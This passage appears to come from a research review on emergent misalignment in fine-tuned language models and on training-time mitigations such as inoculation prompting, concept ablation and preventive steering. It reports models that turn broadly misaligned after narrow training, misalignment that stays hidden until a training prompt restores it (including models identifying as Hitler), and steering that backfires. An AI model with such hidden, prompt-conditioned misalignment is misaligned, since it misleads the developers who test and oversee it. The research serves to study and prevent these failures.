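Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report that the "malicious, evil" prompt almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets without weakening the narrow behavior. Kaczér and colleagues found a large effect in a 32-billion-parameter model but a much smaller one in a 7-billion-parameter model, and the larger model also lost some of the narrow behavior. Drake and Eberstadt used a gentler prompt that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned answers disappeared, but the share of the model's code that was insecure also fell, from 28% to 10%.

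Inoculation prompting adds no training data and almost no computation, but the developer has to know which behavior to ask for. The behavior may also be only hidden, in which case a developer who tests without a system prompt can miss it. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning could lead models to identify as Hitler. None of the inoculated models did so without a system prompt, but the rate was 90% when the researchers restored the training prompt. The inoculated models' rate of general misalignment was 2% without a system prompt and as high as 13% with some other system prompts. For models trained without inoculation, it was 11% without a system prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt tends to bring back more of the behavior when its activations resemble those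 of the training prompt.

#### Removing or adding a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning restricts what training can use, as freezing does, but it restricts directions in the activations instead of parameters. For an unwanted direction p of length 1, each forward pass during training replaces the activation h with

h ← h − (h·p)p

Nothing the model computes along p at that point can affect the loss, so the loss gives no gradient that would strengthen it. After training, the developer stops removing p. Drake and Eberstadt report that Casademunt and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method, cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in a Mistral model. Casademunt's team had found its directions with interpretability tools.

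Drake and Eberstadt's own version removes only the persona direction, in the later layers. Misaligned answers fell to 2.0% of coherent prose, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The rate of insecure code was also slightly lower, at 8.0% compared with 10.4%. The main drawback is that they estimated the direction from the answers of models that were already misaligned, so somebody first had to produce the bad behavior and recognize it.

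Preventive steering adds a malicious persona vector to the model's activations during training and stops adding it afterwards. If the harmful examples push the activations one unit towards the persona and the developer adds that unit artificially, the weights don't have to change to produce it. This was the most effective control in the table, but it greatly weakened the narrow behavior. It also did badly with reinforcement learning, which normally raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66% to 91%. With strong preventive steering, accuracy fell to 38%.

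By the same reasoning, pushing a model *away* from the persona during training could backfire. If the developer subtracts four units, the weights have to learn five to fit the same examples, and all five remain when the subtraction stops. Drake and Eberstadt observed such an effect when they fully fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%, and the increase appeared with all three random seeds. When they steered by the same amount in random directions, the rate was 15% to 19%.

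They conclude that removing the persona direction is not a safe general remedy, and that it suits data like insecure code better than openly harmful advice. But this experiment subtracted a fixed vector, which training can offset by changing the weights to add more of that vector. Concept ablation also removes anything the weights add along that direction, so adding more has no effect. Concept ablation during training on medical advice might therefore not backfire.

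*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a training penalty on increases in a fixed set of internal features that control misaligned behavior. The penalty reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of training data, with no measured loss on the intended task. After enough fine-tuning, the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers.
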